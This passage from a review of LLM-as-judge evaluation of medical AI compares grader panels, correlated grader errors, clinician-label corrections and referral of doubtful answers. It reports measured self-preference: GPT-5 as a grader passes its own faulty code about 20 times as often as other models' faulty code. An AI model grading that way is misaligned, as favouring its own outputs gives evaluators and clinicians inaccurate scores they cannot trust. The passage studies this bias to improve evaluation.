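| Correcting scores with clinician labels | The average error, whatever its cause | Wrong verdicts on single answers | Clinician time for every model compared |
| Sending doubtful answers to clinicians | Errors the grader is unsure about | Confident errors | Clinician time for every answer sent |

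### Panels of graders

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, when most researchers graded with GPT-4 alone. Their panel combined three smaller models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's majority verdict agreed with human annotators at kappas of 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 at the prices of the time.

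GPT-4 was a weak baseline, though. Haiku alone reached 0.75, 0.89 and 0.87, almost the same as the panel, and GPT-4 rose from 0.63 to 0.73 on the first set when the prompt told it not to overthink. The panel's clearer advantage was that its errors were more even across the models being graded, since uneven errors distort a ranking. The standard deviation of its errors across models was 2.2 points, against 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

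Stanford CRFM uses a panel of three models to grade the 13 MedHELM tests that have free-text answers. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each rate an answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the score is the average of the nine ratings. To check the panel's ratings, twenty clinicians rated 56 answers from two of the tests.

| Intraclass correlation | Panel with clinicians | Clinicians with one another | ROUGE with clinicians | BERTScore with clinicians |
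|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests | 0.474 | 0.426 | 0.361 | 0.441 |
| Clinical notes (31 answers) | 0.305 | 0.458 | 0.445 | 0.250 |
| Patients' questions (25 answers) | 0.625 | 0.520 | 0.343 | 0.668 |

The 56 answers are too few to support the MedHELM team's conclusion that the panel can stand in for clinicians. The 95% interval for the panel's 0.474 runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On clinical notes, the panel did worse than both clinicians and ROUGE, which only counts shared words. The team also rescaled each rater's scores before comparing them, which removes any difference in leniency. They did not compare the panel with its three members, so the check cannot show whether three graders were better than one.

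By the team's upper estimate, one update of the leaderboard for nine models costs $11,739, including about $7,300 for the panel. GPT-4o mini's answers cost $39 to produce and $766 to grade.

The strongest health result for a panel comes from another Stanford group, in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025). For each of 30 patients, senior physicians named three facts that the discharge summary must contain, such as a new diagnosis or a follow-up appointment. Ten graders voted on whether an AI-written summary included each fact. Seven physicians judged the same summaries, and their majority vote was the reference.

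On summaries written with GPT-4o, the panel's kappa with the seven physicians was 0.81, while a single physician's kappa with the other six averaged 0.67. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.29, so the panel was at least about as good as one physician and may have been better. On summaries written with DeepSeek-R1, the panel's kappa was only 0.02 higher than a single physician's. A panel of three cheaper graders also met the researchers' standard for matching a physician.

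According to the paper's text, the full panel beat every individual grader, but according to a figure caption it beat only "most" of them. The task suits graders well because physicians had already listed what to look for. Grolleau and colleagues acknowledge that the panel cannot detect a missing fact that no physician named.

### Why more graders add so little

A formula shows how much a panel can help. Suppose k graders score the same answers, their errors vary equally, and the errors of any two graders have a correlation of r. Then:

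variance of the panel's average = variance of one grader × (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

With four graders and a correlation of 0.6, the factor is (1 + 3 × 0.6) ÷ 4 = 0.70. Using four times as many model calls therefore reduces the variance by 30% and the typical size of the error by only 16%.

| Variance left, as a share of one grader's | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 graders | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
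| 4 graders | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 9 graders | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited graders | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The formula covers only the scatter of the errors. If every grader gives 10 points too many, the average is also 10 points too high. Adding graders therefore does not reduce shared leniency, as Afrasyab's comparison of voting rules in the previous section showed with four lenient graders.

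The inverse of the fraction is the number of independent graders that would do as well as the panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated it for nine graders from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. A hundred people had labelled each item. The graders' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders, and adding more graders like them could not raise that number above about 2.6. On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two others, the best member was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent graders.

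Panels are still useful despite Kohli's result, because a researcher without human labels can't tell which grader is best, and a panel protects against picking a bad one. Health results are similar where labels exist. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which describes a grader for the psychological safety of chatbots, cites a study of safety in psychosis where Gemini alone had a kappa of 0.75 and the panel had 0.74. *aipsy-judge* also warns against averaging when one member differs sharply from the rest on the most dangerous answers. If only one grader in five recognises a dangerous answer, a majority vote gives the wrong verdict.

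The choice of graders for a panel matters more than their number. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product descriptions for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.53 between graders from the same family and 0.34 between graders from different families. Its 21 graders were worth about 2.6 independent votes, though together they outperformed any single grader. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) replaced one or two of the most accurate members of small panels with weaker models that made different mistakes, which raised accuracy slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 points. None of these three measurements of correlation used health answers, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

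### What a panel does to self-preference

Pombal and colleagues tested whether a panel of graders from five model families reduces self-preference. For each member, they recalculated the ratio described earlier (how often a grader passes its own failures, divided by how often it passes those of unrelated models) using the panel's majority verdicts.

| Ratio on code | Member alone | Five-family panel |
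|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The panel removed most of GPT-5's advantage, but it still passed faulty code from GPT-5 about four times as often as faulty code from unrelated models. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so other graders must have passed the same code. On the tests of simple instructions, the panel's effect on each member was too small to distinguish from chance.

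Shared mistakes explain part of the remaining error. When every answering model had failed a criterion, the right verdict was always "not met", yet the five largest graders agreed more than expected by chance. They were wrongly passing some of the same criteria, which a vote cannot correct.

Pombal and colleagues' analysis does not support their claim that the improvement comes mainly from accurate members and, to a lesser extent, from a variety of model families. It relates the make-up of 2,497 possible panels to the average self-preference of their members grading alone, which does not measure the effect of voting. Even on that measure, panels with more accurate members had more self-preference.

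They also found that self-preference on the instruction tests fell when they dropped the criteria on which 12 graders disagreed most. This requires no further grading once several graders have marked the answers. For health answers, however, the disputed criteria may be the important ones, such as whether a vague sentence counts as an emergency referral. Dropping them changes what the test measures, and it keeps every criterion on which the graders agree but are wrong. Rewriting a disputed criterion, or asking clinicians to decide it, would keep the question in the test.

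### Barring relatives

The simplest rule against self-preference is that no model may grade answers from its own family. Lingyao Li and colleagues list a milder measure, hiding the name of the model that wrote the answer, but Ansari and colleagues found that names made little difference.

A drawback of barring graders from scoring their own developer's model is that each model is then scored by a different set of graders. Suppose four developers each supply one grader and one answering model, and all four models deserve 60 points out of 100. Grader A gives every answer 10 points too many, the other three graders are accurate, and none favours its own developer's model. When all four graders score every model, each model gets 62.5. Under the exclusion rule, Grader A no longer scores its own developer's model, so that model gets 60 while the other three get 63.3, and it comes last even though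 there was no favouritism to remove.

This is why Afrasyab calls the scores from outside graders a sensitivity analysis, not a corrected ranking. One fix is to subtract each grader's general leniency, as in the previous section. A cleaner fix is to choose graders from developers with no model in the comparison, so that the same panel grades every model.

Neutral graders are hard to find when a leaderboard includes models from all the large developers. Six of MedHELM's nine models came from a developer with a model on the grading panel, and three of those six were graders themselves. Excluding graders from the same developer would have left the OpenAI models with Claude and Llama, the Anthropic models with GPT-4o and Llama, and the Llama model with GPT-4o and Claude. Only the DeepSeek and Gemini models would have kept all three graders.

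Exclusion by developer also misses the links through training data described earlier.

### Correcting the average with clinician labels

Panels and exclusion rules rearrange the opinions of models. Correction brings in clinicians without asking them to read everything. A grader marks all the answers, clinicians mark a random sample of them, and the researcher adds the average difference:

corrected rate = grader's rate on all answers + average of (clinician's verdict − grader's verdict) in the sample

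A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Statisticians use the term *prediction-powered inference* for supplementing a smaller set of human labels with a model's predictions.

Of the 50 answers with Afrasyab's labels, for example, GPT-5.5 approved 84% and the stricter clinician approved 52%. The clinician rejected 17 answers that GPT-5.5 approved, and approved one that GPT-5.5 rejected, so the average difference (clinician minus GPT-5.5) is (1 − 17) ÷ 50 = −0.32. These counts give a 95% interval of about −0.46 to −0.18.

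Suppose GPT-5.5 graded 10,000 similar answers and again approved 84%. The corrected rate is 0.84 − 0.32 = 0.52, with an interval of about 0.38 to 0.66. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the 50 clinician labels, since the sampling error in the grader's approval rate is less than one point. Grading 100,000 answers would barely narrow the interval, but using 200 clinician labels would halve its width, to about 7 points either side.

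In this case the grader saved no clinician time. The clinician's 50 verdicts alone give 52%, with an interval just as wide. GPT-5.5's verdicts were so weakly related to the clinician's that even the best weighting of them would reduce the number of labels needed by only about 12%.

A better grader reduces the number of physician labels needed by much more. In the Mayo Clinic study by Collaco and colleagues, the grader and the physicians disagreed on whether a response was correct in 85 of 1,285 exchanges. With a grader that good and a large number of graded exchanges, about 100 physician labels would be enough to estimate the assistant's accuracy to within 5 percentage points, compared with about 310 without the grader.

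Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the grader is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. For the newest models, a more capable grader may not exist. The larger saving is possible with the Mayo grader because, although it ran on the same model as the assistant, it could also consult approved guidance and was right far more often than the assistant.

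The corrected rate also depends on the clinicians' standard. The more lenient clinician in Afrasyab's study approved 70% of the same answers, and using that clinician's labels would make the difference −0.14 and the corrected rate 0.70. More labels from either clinician would not show which standard is right.

### A correction for each model

Another method uses the grader's error rates. In the previous section, m was the share of truly met criteria that the grader fails and f the share of unmet criteria that it passes. Rearranging the formula given there recovers the true rate:

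true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

Lee and colleagues base their method on this 1978 formula and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in m and f. *Med-HEAL* (2026) applies it to GPT-4o's grading of questions about patients' records, with medical students' reviews as the reference.

The corrected score depends on using the right error rates. The favoured model B in the earlier example had an observed rate of 0.656, with m = 0.05 and f = 0.25. The formula gives (0.656 − 0.25) ÷ 0.70 = 0.58, which is B's true rate. If the researcher measured f on model A's answers instead and got 0.15, the formula would give B about 0.63, above A's 0.60. The correction would then preserve the favouritism while making the score look more trustworthy. Fiedler therefore advises against sharing one labelled set across models unless the researcher can justify it.

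Adding the average difference has the same weakness, so both methods need clinician labels for every model. Close comparisons therefore take a lot of clinician time. With a grader as good as the Mayo one, measuring the gap between two models to within 2 points would take nearly 1,300 labels per model if the samples were independent. At just under four minutes per answer, that is about 80 hours of reading per model, not counting any checks by a second clinician.

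The formula also magnifies errors when the grader is weak. When 1 − m − f is 0.25, as for GPT-5.5 against the stricter clinician, a 2-point error in the observed rate becomes an 8-point error in the corrected rate.

### Choosing the answers to label

To correct an average, clinicians need to label a random sample of the answers it covers. Finding missed dangers calls for a quite different sample. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) needed both kinds. Its main grader flagged 44% of 120 answers as unsafe, while the clinicians' majority flagged only 6.7%. The grader was far too strict, so a correction would have lowered the unsafe rate by about 37 percentage points.

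The grader caught every unsafe answer in that set, but there were only about eight, too few for a reliable estimate of recall. The researchers then collected 72 answers that were more likely to be unsafe, for example because the prompt forced the model to commit to an answer. They chose them by the type of case and prompt, not by the grader's verdict, because choosing answers the grader had flagged would have left out the unsafe ones it missed. The grader caught seven of the eight unsafe answers in the new set, but eight is still a small number. A set like this overstates how common unsafe answers are, so researchers can use it to correct the overall rate only if they reweight it.

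Missing labels can bias either sample. In the same study, 21 of 90 responses were cut off or impossible to judge, so clinicians could not use them. These responses came disproportionately from groups that both graders had rated unsafe.

Researchers can also use clinician labels to train a grader. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tuned a small model called PrecepTron this way, and 93 physician-scored answers from just two cases improved its grading. On real emergency cases, PrecepTron agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. A trained grader will probably agree better with the labels it learned from than with new ones, so researchers need fresh labels to correct its scores.

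### Sending doubtful answers to clinicians

Correcting an average score does not stop a particular unsafe answer from passing. To catch such answers, a hospital can let the grader handle clear cases and send doubtful ones to clinicians. A case may count as doubtful if a single grader's confidence score is low or a panel's vote is split. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a related method by Jung and colleagues, which sends an answer from a cheap grader to a stronger one when the cheap grader's confidence is low.

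Rechecking doubtful verdicts works only if graders are unsure when they are wrong, and often they are not. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined the most confident errors of Jev, a grader that returns probabilities without explanation, on tests that included HealthBench. Three language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. Passing Jev's doubtful verdicts to one of these models raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, even when the cut-off for doubt was chosen in hindsight. Passing on only the doubtful verdicts did save money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as Jev.

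Clinicians would correct more of the doubtful verdicts than another model does, but they can't correct confident errors if they see only the doubtful verdicts. Referring only the items a panel disagrees on also misses errors. All nine of Kohli's graders agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of them. MedQADE's two best graders never abstained, so a hospital relying on their abstentions would have sent nothing to its physicians.

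The remedy is to have clinicians also read a random sample of the answers that the graders passed with confidence. The sample has to be fairly large, because if clinicians read 100 of these answers and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

### What a study should report

Readers can judge these remedies only if a study describes its grading in enough detail. Collaco and colleagues name their grader (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and report its temperature, its limits on reasoning and output, the number of retries and the full prompt. They also give an access date of 30 June 2026, but the patients' exchanges continued until 6 August, so the later ones must have been graded after that date. Because a company can change a model without changing its name, readers need the date on which the grading ran.

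Some recent papers set out rules for reporting, and Fiedler's guidance from May 2026 covers the statistics. A study should state whether its scores are raw or corrected, which correction method it used, how many human labels it had, and whether it collected those labels separately for each model. It should report the grader's error rates with confidence intervals, and explain whether each interval reflects the choice of questions, the choice of labelled answers or repeated runs. If it compares two models, it should also report how much the grader's error rates differ between them.

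In April 2026, Chenyu Li and colleagues proposed MedJUDGE, a non-binding framework that covers clinical safety. They ask for agreement with experts first and then for separate safety tests, because a grader can score consistently and still favour models from its own family. The tests become stricter as clinical risk rises, and one risk tier also requires an outside audit of the bias testing.

Agreement among clinicians should be measured as carefully as the grader's agreement with them. Grolleau and colleagues used the fairer comparison described earlier, between a held-out physician and the majority of the others. MedHELM compared its panel with the average of several clinicians but compared clinicians with one another in pairs, which favours the panel.

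A study that uses several graders should publish each one's results separately and state which graders belong to the same model family as an answering model. MedHELM lists its panel members, so readers can see that three of them are also on the leaderboard, but averaging nine ratings hides how each scored itself. Afrasyab published every grader's verdict on every answer, so anyone can remove GPT-5.5 from the panel and recalculate the ranking.
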